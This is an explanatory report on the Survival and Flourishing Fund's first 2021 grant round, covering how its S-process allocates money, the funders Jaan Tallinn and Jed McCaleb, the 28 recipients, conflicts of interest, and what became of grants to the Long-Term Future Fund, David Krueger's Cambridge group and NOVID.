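# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first grant round of 2021

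## How the fund chose its grants in 2021

In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a grant round for two philanthropists, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. Six evaluators studied the applications, and the round produced recommendations for about $9.76 million in grants, mostly to groups working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and on other dangers to humanity's survival. SFF published the list in its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), warning that some of the grants might not happen if Tallinn or McCaleb found them too difficult or slow to finalise.

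### The fund and its timetable

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It gathers applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide where their own money goes. It started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF also has a donor-advised fund, an account from which the holder recommends grants, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. In late 2019 SFF was still a funder alongside Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). By the first half of 2021 the only funders were Tallinn and McCaleb.

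The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required applicants in the previous round to have charity status or a host that had it. The 2021 list reflects the same arrangement. SFF names a "receiving charity" beside each recipient, and for a small project this is often a larger organization that accepts the money on its behalf.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set an application deadline of 13 March 2021 and planned to distribute between $9 million and $10 million in June, according to its *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021). It welcomed late applications but left the evaluators, whom it calls "recommenders", free to ignore them. Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone were the four of the six recommenders who agreed to make their names public. Habryka also served in 2019, 2020 and the second half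 of 2021.

### The S-process, step by step

SFF turns the recommenders' judgements into sums of money with the "Simulation Process", or S-process, which Critch helped to develop. SFF confirms only the outline of the process for this round. Recommenders stated numerically how valuable funding would be to each applicant and revised those numbers in discussion. Funders stated numerically how valuable it would be to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, and the funders made final adjustments.

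The finer details of the process come from two participants, neither of whom was writing about this round in particular. Larks, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and time, roughly summarized the process in a comment under *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a post advertising the next round. Larks cautioned that the summary was based on memory and on involvement in only one part of the process. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in that next round and described it at length in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*.

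Their accounts probably fit the first half of 2021 too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) refers to a "spreadsheet". In the first half of 2021, the fund wrote of a "table" and an "app", and its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) repeats that description almost word for word. The software therefore seems to have changed before this round.

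A recommender starts by drawing a curve for an application. SFF's term for the curve is a marginal value function: it gives the value of the next dollar to the applicant at each level of funding already given. On both participants' accounts the recommender enters the value of the first dollar and the sum at which one more dollar would be worth nothing. A third setting bends the line between those two points, so that the value holds up for longer or drops away sooner. Without a bend the curve is

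v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/m)

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, m is the sum at which the value reaches zero, and x is the money the applicant has so far. The units are arbitrary. A recommender who multiplied every first-dollar value by ten would end up with the same grants, because the software compares each recommender's numbers only with that recommender's other numbers.

Then the recommenders read one another's notes, talk and revise. In Mowshowitz's round this took four meetings of several hours each, and the software flagged disagreements worth discussing. These discussions could redirect a lot of money. A question Mowshowitz asked about one applicant, the EA Infrastructure Fund, led a colleague to support giving it far more than Mowshowitz thought it should get.

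The funders draw the same kind of curves for the recommenders. Larks recalled that the funders read the notes and reviewed recordings of the discussions before doing so. The simulation then allocates the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender to whom the funder most values giving the next dollar, and then to the applicant to whom that recommender most values giving it. The software updates all the curves and repeats the process. SFF has confirmed that funders drew curves in this round, but the $1,000 increments appear only in participants' accounts.

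The funders did not have to follow the simulation's result. They could adjust the final amounts, and they could use what they had learned to make grants that were not endorsed in the round, so a published amount may not be the simulation's exact output.

### A worked example

In an invented example with straight-line curves, one funder has $600,000 and two recommenders, A and B. The funder's curve for A starts at 1.0 and reaches zero at $1 million, while the curve for B starts at 0.8 and reaches zero at $800,000. The first $200,000 therefore all goes through A, whose value to the funder falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The two curves then fall at the same rate, so A and B share the remaining $400,000 equally. In total, A directs $400,000 and B directs $200,000.

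| Applicant | A's first-dollar value | B's first-dollar value | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 (zero at $500,000) | 0 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Y | 6 (zero at $300,000) | 2 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Z | 0 | 9 (zero at $300,000) | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A gives the first $200,000 to X, at which point A values another dollar for X at 6, the same as the first dollar for Y. A then splits the other $200,000 evenly between them. B gives everything to Z because, even after $200,000, B values the next dollar for Z at 3 and never values a dollar for Y above 2.

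If grants required both recommenders' support, only Y would get funding, even though Y is nobody's first choice. SFF designed the S-process to avoid this by favouring applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and it told readers not to take the list as the group's average opinion.

### The veto

One enthusiastic recommender could be enough for a grant to get through the simulation, but any of the six recommenders could veto SFF's endorsement of it. A funder could still make a vetoed grant, but it would not appear among the round's recommendations. SFF promised to list all of its own grants on its homepage eventually, though not as S-process grants if a recommender had withheld endorsement. It did not say how many vetoes there were. The $9.76 million total therefore covers only endorsed grants, and Tallinn or McCaleb may have given more based on what they learned in the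 round.

SFF had described the veto in the same terms in 2019 and 2020. It left the veto out of its announcement for the second half of 2021 because, according to Mowshowitz, the recommenders in that round had voted unanimously to give it up. A recommender who had a veto and didn't use it would seem to approve of every grant on the list, while using it would hide a grant that was going ahead anyway. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto one organisation, and preferred its grant to be public. By the first half of 2022, SFF had replaced the veto with an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wished to disown publicly. It marked one grant this way, $100,000 for the Earth Law Center (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

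### Does one enthusiast choose well?

Larks considered it an advantage that an application "really liked by any one evaluator" gets money even if the others dislike it, unless they can change that evaluator's mind. The system also saves work, since not every recommender has to study every application. This works better for unusual projects than a committee vote, as with applicant Z in the example above.

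The drawback is that strong dislike counts for no more than indifference. In the example, X would still get its $300,000 even if B thought it harmful. Mowshowitz met this problem when he objected strongly to funding the AI Objectives Institute, whose work he regarded as harmful on balance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) nevertheless lists a recommendation of $485,000 for it. The earlier round's veto would have removed that entry from the list without stopping the money. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, visible to everyone, and ensuring that applicants with majority support get their money before the individual turns begin. SFF later added a counterweight to individual enthusiasm. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists an extra allocation by a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which, judging by its name, averages the group's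 views.

Larks also thought that recommenders have less incentive to be dishonest than under other systems. That may be right, but some incentive remains. Consider a version of the example in which B values Y exactly as much as Z (9 for the first dollar, falling to zero at $300,000). If B reports this honestly, some of its money goes to Y, A shifts some of its own money from Y to X, and the result is about $333,000 for X and $133,000 each for Y and Z. If B instead pretends to value Y at only 2, A pays for Y and B's whole $200,000 goes to Z, so Y gets $100,000 and Z gets $200,000. The second outcome is about 4 per cent better by B's true curves, so B gains by understating how much it values a grant that A also values.

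Mowshowitz, who was one of the recommenders, also found the strategic options "abundant", because whoever funded an applicant that several recommenders liked had less left for other favourites. He believed that his colleagues did not exploit these options. They wanted to cooperate, and they knew that a recommender who manipulated the system too much might direct less money in that round and not be invited back. Honesty therefore seems to have depended at least as much on the people and their reputations as on the mathematics.

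### Large requests, familiar names and too much money

Mowshowitz's first main complaint is that the S-process rewards applicants for asking for large sums, which follows from the shape of the curves. In the original example, if Y persuades A that it could use up to $600,000 instead of $300,000, A still values Y's first dollar at 6, but the line falls half as steeply. Y's grant rises from $100,000 to about $133,000, and X's grant falls by the same amount.

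Recommenders could correct for this by adjusting the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they fell far short of a full correction. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request. The opposite happened with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on feeding people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Recommenders differed on how much money the alliance could use, and it received the highest of their estimates. The round in the first half of 2021 probably used the same default curves, and if so, it had the same bias.

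More money makes the bias worse. Once there is enough to fund every applicant until its curve reaches zero, the value of an applicant's first dollar no longer affects how much it receives. Mowshowitz thought his round came close to this. He wrote that any recommender who controlled the whole budget alone would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good places to give it. The group nearly managed to spend it all, but only by pooling everyone's favourites. To get a grant, an applicant mostly had to convince one person that funding it was better than doing nothing.

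Mowshowitz had good evidence for this, since he could see the other recommenders' numbers, but it came from a different pool of applicants. In the first half of 2021, the recommended total fell within the range SFF had announced beforehand, which is as consistent with a well-matched budget as with a surplus. His claim was also limited to existing charities of a familiar type. Replying to a reader on LessWrong, a discussion site whose team was among the round's recipients, he agreed that far larger sums could pay for things nobody was then attempting, though less efficiently per dollar.

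His other complaint was that recommenders favoured what was familiar. Most of the money in his round went to organisations with explicit ties to effective altruism, although SFF has no formal link to that movement. He thought this was partly because people in the movement knew that SFF existed and how to apply, and recommenders could vouch for people they had met. A familiar label also made recommenders more comfortable trusting an applicant. The underlying problem was a shortage of time. Recommenders had many applications to judge alongside their ordinary work, so they relied on impressions they already had, and some grants of six or seven figures were made after very little investigation.

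Ties to a recommender could also cost an applicant money. Recommenders in Mowshowitz's round declared their conflicts of interest and could not fund organisations where they had one. Mowshowitz therefore could not fund Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, and thought it lost a decent amount as a result. Such a rule matters because the field is small and some recommenders had ties to recipients. Larks also recalled conflict-of-interest policies, but SFF did not publish the ones it applied in the first half of 2021.

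Mowshowitz is not neutral on this point, as he opens by declaring deep disagreements with effective altruism. One reader objected that his strong language obscures his own statement that the movement does unusually well compared with the alternatives. He replied that a thing can be exceptional and still have something badly wrong with it. As a remedy, he proposed paid assistants who would investigate every applicant before the recommenders began, check facts and question the organisations. Another reader had been hoping for some time that SFF and similar funds with volunteer evaluators would try this.

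## Where the money came from and who was to receive it

The round was 2.7 times the size of the one before it, and Tallinn supplied the whole increase of $6.15 million. McCaleb gave about as much as before. SFF stopped adding money of its own, which left Tallinn and McCaleb as the only funders.

### The funders, 2019 to 2021

The table sums the individual grants in SFF's announcements. The figures for the first half of 2020 come from the full list of grants on SFF's website.

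| Round ($ million) | Tallinn | SFF's own money | McCaleb | Casey and Family Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1.09 | 0.92 | – | – | 2.01 |
| First half of 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.25 | – | 1.82 |
| Second half of 2020 | 2.71 | 0.65 | 0.25 | – | 3.61 |
| First half of 2021 | 9.51 | – | 0.24 | – | 9.76 |
| Second half of 2021 | 8.86 | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9.61 |

Tallinn's share rose from 51 per cent in early 2020 to 75 per cent later that year and 97.5 per cent in this round. The earlier shares understate how much SFF depended on him, because its founding grant of about $2 million was also originally his money. The grants SFF recommended from its own account totalled $3.10 million by the end of 2020, including $0.88 million in an earlier round in 2019, so if it paid them all, it had money beyond the founding grant.

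McCaleb's figure hardly moves. It is exactly $250,000 in three rounds and $243,000 in this one, which looks like a fixed budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the round's expected range while applications were still open, before anyone knew how good they would be, and named only Tallinn as its partner. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the next three rounds stayed near this new level, at between $8 million and $10 million each, and the first round of 2023 reached $21 million.

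That page describes the $9.756 million for this round as "distributed". The figure exactly equals the sum of the recommendations, even though SFF had warned that some grants might fall through, so it is probably the total recommended rather than the total paid.

### Tallinn's pledge in ether

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, made a commitment covering the years 2020 to 2024. He tied it to ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain:

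minimum giving for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

For 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so he owed at least $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million in "endpoint grants", his term for grants to organisations doing the work, rather than transfers between funds. In 2020 he had given $4.3 million, about twice the minimum he owed that year. Between 2020 and 2021, the minimum rose roughly sevenfold and his giving roughly fivefold.

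Because the pledge used the lowest price, a brief spike did not increase what he owed, and a crash in December would have reduced it. When SFF estimated the size of the round in early 2021, he could know the most he might owe for that year, but not the final sum.

Most of Tallinn's giving seems to have gone through SFF. Its two rounds in 2021 recommended $18.4 million of his money, which would have met the pledge if he had paid all of it within the year, but he probably did not. The two rounds assigned $2.79 million to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which both regrant money to others. But he counted only $1.9 million in 2021 for those two funds and two other regranters combined. On those figures, at least $0.9 million of what SFF listed for the two funds reached them after 2021 or not at all.

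The pledge required Tallinn to give much more in 2021 than in 2020, but it did not require him to give through SFF or to exceed the minimum by more than $7 million. He could probably afford to because his fortune had grown with the cryptocurrency market. The best evidence for this inference is Kahn's (2020) interview with him in *Fortune*, *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, from a few months before the round. Kahn reported that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and cited another publication's estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. Tallinn had given the London company Faculty AI ether and bitcoin worth about $750,000 at the time of the gifts. He told Kahn that converting them to cash first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. Kahn did not report how much ether Tallinn held, and SFF's list, which is in dollars, does not show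 whether he paid the round's grants in cryptocurrency.

The crypto boom alone does not explain how much funders gave through SFF. McCaleb co-founded Ripple, the company associated with the cryptocurrency XRP, and was selling his XRP in 2021. Protos, in *Crypto billionaire Jed McCaleb nearly out of XRP to dump* (2021), estimated that the sales had brought him about $1.95 billion in six months. The estimate is rough because it uses an average price of $0.82 for a period in which XRP traded between $0.22 and $1.96. By that estimate, his $243,000 in this round was about $1 for every $8,000 he received from the sales, though he may have given far more elsewhere. Tallinn, by contrast, had promised in advance to give more if the price of ether rose.

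### The 28 recipients

The table combines the two funders' grants. The classification in the last column is this reference's, not SFF's. "Risk" covers research, policy work and regranting on threats to humanity in general, and "community" covers groups that serve the rationality and effective altruism movements. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism.

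| Recipient | Total | Of which McCaleb | Receiving charity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | – | CFAR | Community |
| LessWrong | $1,055,000 | – | CFAR | Community |
| Alpenglow Group Limited | $1,013,000 | – | CEA | Risk |
| David Krueger's research group, Cambridge | $1,000,000 | – | Cambridge in America | AI |
| Andrew Critch, UC Berkeley | $898,000 | – | UC Berkeley Foundation | AI |
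| Long-Term Future Fund | $675,000 | – | CEA | Risk |
| BERI–FHI Collaboration | $495,000 | $17,000 | BERI | Risk |
| Expii | $388,000 | $41,000 | Idea Foundry | Other |
| BERI–SERI Collaboration | $347,000 | $14,000 | BERI | Risk |
| AI Impacts | $303,000 | $82,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI |
| Generation Pledge | $291,000 | – | Itself | Community |
| Legal Priorities Project | $265,000 | – | Itself | Risk |
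| Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart | $253,000 | – | BERI | AI |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | – | Rethink Charity | AI |
| New Science Research | $198,000 | $51,000 | Itself | Other |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $175,000 | – | Players Philanthropy Fund | Risk |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | $171,000 | – | Founders for Good | Risk |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $145,000 | – | Cambridge in America | Risk |
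| Charter Cities Institute | $137,000 | – | Itself | Other |
| Moonlight Institute | $127,000 | – | Itself | Other |
| Convergence: Project AI Clarity | $103,000 | – | Convergence Analysis | AI |
| Viento | $102,000 | – | Social Good Fund | Other |
| Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | $82,000 | $21,000 | Itself | Community |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $48,000 | – | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | Risk |
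| BERI–CSER Collaboration | $37,000 | – | BERI | Risk |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $17,000 | $17,000 | BERI | AI |
| Convergence | $13,000 | – | Itself | Risk |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | $11,000 | – | Carnegie Mellon University | Other |

The three BERI collaborations support the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Alpenglow is a British policy institute, later renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

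The five largest recipients were to get 53 per cent of the money, and the ten smallest were to share 7 per cent.

| Type | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | $3.38 million | 35% |
| AI | $2.77 million | 28% |
| Community | $2.64 million | 27% |
| Other | $0.96 million | 10% |

The AI share is a minimum, because several recipients in other categories also worked on AI. Counting all the money for LessWrong, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FHI collaboration as AI work would raise it to 51 per cent, which is certainly too high. The community share is easier to defend, since more than four-fifths of it went to CFAR and LessWrong. Moonlight Institute and Viento are under "other" because SFF gives no purpose for either grant beyond general support.

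SFF's records contain one discrepancy. The announcement lists Trager and Barnhart as the recipients of the $253,000, for work on AI governance in collaboration with the Centre for the Governance of AI, while the full list names the centre itself. Following the full list would bring the number of recipients to 27 and the centre's total to $270,000, but would not change the shares by type.

About 38 per cent of McCaleb's money was for Expii, which offers online lessons in mathematics and science, and New Science Research, which wants to build new institutions for the life sciences, compared with 5 per cent of Tallinn's. Both funders drew on the same six recommenders, so McCaleb presumably trusted different ones than Tallinn did, or changed the amounts at the end. His support mattered most to AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop and was to receive 27 per cent of its grant from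 him.

### Where the cheques were to go

Eight of the 28 recipients were to receive their money directly. The other 20, which accounted for 76 per cent of the total, were to receive theirs through another organisation or a university.

Three receiving charities were to take in 52 per cent of the round: CFAR ($2.26 million), the Centre for Effective Altruism ($1.69 million) and BERI ($1.15 million). Cambridge in America, which accepts gifts for the University of Cambridge, was fourth with $1.145 million. SFF named the project each grant was meant to support, so the charities were not free to spend all of this money as they chose. CFAR, for example, could not use the $1,055,000 for LessWrong on its workshops. But much of the field depended on a few organisations for its paperwork, and a legal or administrative problem at one of them could have held up several grants at once.

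### Ties between evaluators and recipients

Two of the four named recommenders had ties to recipients. Oliver Habryka led the team behind LessWrong and, according to the *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), served on the Long-Term Future Fund's regular team while the fund was applying to SFF. Katja Grace led AI Impacts. Together, the three organisations were to receive $2.03 million, or 21 per cent of the round. Including CFAR, which hosted LessWrong, raises the share to 33 per cent.

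Mowshowitz described a conflict-of-interest rule for the next round. If SFF already applied it in this one, Habryka allocated nothing to LessWrong through his own curves, and LessWrong's $1,055,000 came through the other five recommenders or the funders' final adjustments.

Large grants to such organisations do not in themselves show that anyone broke the rule. In the second half of 2021, when Habryka was again a recommender, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,417,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $880,000 for his own team, Lightcone Infrastructure. Mowshowitz also had a conflict with Lightcone, so at most four of the six recommenders were free to support it. The rule stops recommenders from directing money to their own organisations, but it has an obvious gap, because the S-process relies on discussion and recommenders who talk for hours about a small field will know which organisations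 their colleagues belong to.

SFF published no declarations of interest for this round, so there is no official record of any ties Adam Marblestone or Ben Hoskin may have had. Outsiders cannot check the two anonymous recommenders for ties at all.

The people who created and paid for the process also had ties to grant recipients. Critch, SFF's founder, was to receive the fifth-largest grant, for his research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. SFF also names him as a co-founder of CFAR, the largest recipient. He was a recommender in late 2019 but is not among the four recommenders named for this round.

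Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was to receive $145,000 directly and $37,000 in support through BERI. A donor may give to his own institute, so this matters less than a recommender's tie would. His investments raise a harder question, because he was paying for research on the dangers of an industry in which he had a stake. In May 2021, while the grant round was under way, the AI developer Anthropic announced a $124 million investment round that Tallinn had led. Nothing on the list of grants suggests that his stake affected any of them, but a recusal rule for recommenders would not have covered it.

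### The 2026 round

SFF now handles far more money than in 2021. In 2025 Tallinn was still the only funder of its main round, which was to distribute $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). For its 2026 main round, SFF expects $63.64 million, six and a half times the total for the first half of 2021 and more than twice the top of its own $14–28 million estimate.

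This time the growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who joined Tallinn as a funder. His 2026 grants on SFF's full list total about $29 million. Tallinn's come to about $25 million outright and $9 million in matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Tallinn's total is close to the 2025 figure, although he has become much richer. *Forbes* put his fortune at more than $20 billion in November 2026, after Anthropic's stock market flotation.

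SFF introduced the matching pledges in 2025. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) called them an experiment to encourage applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

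## The Long-Term Future Fund and two university researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to people and projects that aim to improve the distant future, is one recipient that publicly confirmed receiving its money from the round. It had also advanced money to two other applicants, David Krueger's research group at Cambridge and the developer of a pandemic app called NOVID, on the understanding that SFF would pay some of it back. Because of this, the amounts on SFF's list can overstate what a recipient gained.

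### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in 2020. According to its grant report *May 2021* (2021), it expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021 and had asked SFF for $1–1.5 million to help fill the gap. SFF recommended $675,000, or 45–68 per cent of the request, all of it from Tallinn. In the fund's next report, *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues confirmed that it had received this amount.

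*Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) covers the rest of the year. Together, the three reports give a fair picture of the fund's spending.

| Report | Grants made | Recipients | Large grants the fund received |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (from November 2020) | $1,650,795 | 27 | – |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 | $675,000 from SFF's round |
| December 2021 (from August) | $2,081,577 | 34 | $1,417,000 from SFF's next round, $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy |
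| Total | $4,714,841 | | $4,675,000 |

The fund therefore spent about $4.7 million, which was 3.4 times its 2020 spending and in the lower half of the range it had expected. The figure for the calendar year may be slightly lower, since the first report starts in November 2020. SFF's $675,000 was 14 per cent of the total. That money can't explain the start of the growth, because by early April, while SFF was still evaluating applications, the fund had already made more grants than in all of 2020.

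It is harder to say whether the fund would have made fewer grants without SFF. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who was then a guest manager of the fund, wrote in the May report that AI safety was not very short of money and that the fund could probably raise what it needed for good opportunities. Two grants in the July report fit that view. Another donor covered $372,000 of the $572,000 that the fund had allocated to a forecasting tournament on existential risks. Another funder paid $80,000 of the $257,000 that the Centre for the Governance of AI wanted for setting up as an independent nonprofit.

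Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, described tighter finances. In the second half of 2021 the fund asked large institutions for money so that it could afford every grant it thought good enough, and Bergal expected that small donors would no longer be able to sustain it. Both views can be right, because the money existed but the fund had to ask for it. On that reading, SFF's first grant mattered more as an early step towards relying on a few large funders than for any particular project.

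In its next round, SFF granted the fund $1,417,000, which was 2.1 times the first grant and within the range the fund had requested in the spring. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker and Bergal's employer, added $2,583,000. The two grants total exactly $4 million, so Open Philanthropy probably chose its amount to reach that target. If so, a larger grant from SFF would have saved Open Philanthropy money without giving the fund any more.

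Bergal and colleagues dated both grants to the end of 2021. Tallinn probably paid part of SFF's share later, since he reported a low regranting total for that year in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* (2022).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nothing for the Long-Term Future Fund in the three rounds after that, then $692,000 in the second half of 2023.

### David Krueger's group at Cambridge

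Krueger had just been appointed to the University of Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, so his group had no previous budget. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $200,000 for PhD students and computing equipment. SFF then recommended $1 million for general support.

SFF published no reasons for its grant, but Adam Gleave, who assessed Krueger's application for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained his. He thought that only one university lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. At a second lab, students interested in safety could research it during their PhDs, which he estimated would save each of them six months to a year of catching up afterwards. The lab could also recruit people with no connection to effective altruism. Gleave would have been even more enthusiastic about a lab at Stanford or MIT.

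Krueger needed some of the money quickly. He had received his job offer after many funding deadlines had passed, so that year's applicants were not eligible for most scholarships, and few were open to students from abroad anyway. The lab had about two graphics processors per student, scattered across many small machines. A grant in the spring let Krueger make offers to students before competing universities' deadlines passed. SFF planned to distribute its money in June, too late for some of those decisions, so its grant probably did more for the group's later growth than for its first hires.

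Gleave also worried that Krueger could spend the unrestricted grant on a student the fund would not have chosen, and that the new lab would matter less if more senior researchers became available to supervise students. He thought the grant "barely" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone. SFF's grant was also unrestricted and much larger, so both doubts apply to it more strongly.

The Long-Term Future Fund expected SFF to want to support Krueger as well, and arranged to share the cost. The first $120,000 of anything SFF decided to give him would go back to the fund instead. With a grant of $1 million, the sums are:

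- new money for the group: $1,000,000 − $120,000 = $880,000
- the group's total from both funders: $200,000 + $880,000 = $1,080,000
- the Long-Term Future Fund's final cost: $200,000 − $120,000 = $80,000

Tallinn would still have paid out $1 million, but $120,000 of it would have replaced money the group already had. Adding the two published grants gives $1.2 million, which counts that $120,000 twice. The Long-Term Future Fund could spend the refund on someone else, but Krueger gained nothing from it.

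All this assumes that SFF paid the refund, but there is little public evidence that it did. The $675,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund reported receiving exactly matches SFF's separate recommendation for the fund, so it cannot include $120,000 for Krueger. Bergal and colleagues mentioned no refund when they announced that money or the two larger grants at the end of the year. The ARM Fund's *Grants* (2023), a later list from the same grantmaking team, still gives the full $200,000 for Krueger, but it might do so even if SFF had reimbursed part of the grant. If SFF never paid the refund, the group was due the whole $1.2 million.

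SFF repeats the $1 million in its full list of recommendations but does not say whether Tallinn paid it. The group began to take shape that year. Bergal and colleagues reported a grant of $85,530 to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Krueger's PhD student at Cambridge, to make his research more productive. Gleave was particularly pleased that student and supervisor shared an interest in safety, the benefit he had hoped the lab would bring. This grant was separate from the two made to the group, so Krasheninnikov's work did not result from SFF's $1 million alone.

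### NOVID and the grant to Expii

The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar arrangement for NOVID, a phone app by Po-Shen Loh, a mathematics professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Most contact-tracing apps warned people after they had been near someone with COVID-19. NOVID warned users when a case appeared several steps away in their network of contacts, so they could take precautions before being exposed. IEEE Spectrum's *NOVID Tracing App Scans Your Social Circle for COVID-19 Risk* explained that the app mapped this network using ultrasound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

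Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application, thought NOVID a better fit for other funders, because it needed far more than the Long-Term Future Fund's largest grants and the fund cared mainly about the long term. But those funders needed a few more months to decide, and NOVID needed a commitment sooner. So the fund paid $100,000 as an advance. If SFF later gave NOVID more than $100,000, the next $100,000 would go to the fund:

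refund = the part of SFF's grant above $100,000, up to a maximum of $100,000

A grant of $150,000 would therefore return $50,000, and a grant of $200,000 or more would return the full $100,000. Loh's total from the two funders would stay at $200,000 for any SFF grant between $100,000 and $200,000, and would equal SFF's grant above that. In Krueger's case, by contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund meant to bear $80,000 of the cost itself.

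SFF's list for the round doesn't include NOVID, but Expii, the online-lessons company that was to receive $388,000, also ran the app. Apple's App Store page for Expii's *NOVID* lists the company as publisher, and the app's website, NOVID's *A new approach to pandemics* (2020), carries Expii's copyright notice. Technical.ly's *How apps empower users to weigh their COVID-19 risk* identifies Loh as the founder of Expii and the developer of NOVID.

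The grant to Expii was therefore probably SFF's decision on NOVID. The timing fits, and no other recipient in the round has a known connection to the app. Seven months after the Long-Term Future Fund's report, a commenter on the forum version, *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations*, asked whether SFF had funded NOVID. Someone in the discussion guessed from SFF's website that it had not, perhaps missing the link because they were looking for the app's name.

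| | Krueger's group | Loh and Expii |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| SFF's recommendation | $1,000,000 | $388,000 |
| Refund due under the arrangement | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Recipient's total after the refund | $1,080,000 | $388,000 |
| Recipient's total without a refund | $1,200,000 | $488,000 |

The NOVID column has an additional uncertainty because SFF described its grant as general support of Expii. The company could have spent the money on its lessons, and the two funders might have disagreed about whether such a grant counted as funding for NOVID. The Long-Term Future Fund's later announcements of money received don't mention this refund either. If both refunds had arrived, the fund would have gained $895,000 from the round instead of $675,000, still less than the $1 million at the low end of its request.

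One reader of the May report questioned funding NOVID, arguing that the United States was already most of the way to herd immunity and would have too few infections to test the app. A fund manager replied that the fund had made the decision in late March or early April, when it looked like the last chance to test the idea, but admitted to being less excited about it in hindsight. The app also needed many users in one place to be useful. Gooen had run it in Berkeley for about three weeks without seeing any cases in his network. He thought this was because he stayed at home and few people nearby had the app.

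According to its website, NOVID eventually had 132,371 users, and its App Store page lists Georgia Tech, Harvard and Santa Fe among the places it was designed for. The project also produced some research for future pandemics, which had been one of Gooen's main reasons for funding it. In *Lessons Learned in Piloting a Digital Personalized COVID-19 “Radar”*, Loh, Bershteyn and Yee described a trial on a university campus. They argued that take-up of contact-tracing apps in general was low because users got little in return for the risk to their privacy, and that an app with direct benefits could do better.

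### Andrew Critch at Berkeley

SFF recommended $898,000 for Critch's work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The centre also had a much larger grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which lists $11,955,246 to it in January 2021, though that may have been meant to last several years. In its previous round, SFF had recommended $779,000 of Tallinn's money for the centre as a whole, but this time it recommended nothing for the centre in general.

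That researcher, Critch, was also SFF's founder. SFF did not explain how it dealt with this, or whether he was one of the two anonymous recommenders. The grant is on the list, so none of the six recommenders vetoed it, but Tallinn could have paid Critch even after a veto. The process therefore offered little protection against a funder favouring a colleague. It could provide a second opinion, but outsiders cannot tell how favourable that opinion was without the recommenders' numbers.

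Critch may also have had an advantage as an applicant, because he helped to design the S-process and would know better than most how it rewards large requests. There is no evidence that he used this knowledge, and other applicants who had no part in designing the process received more.

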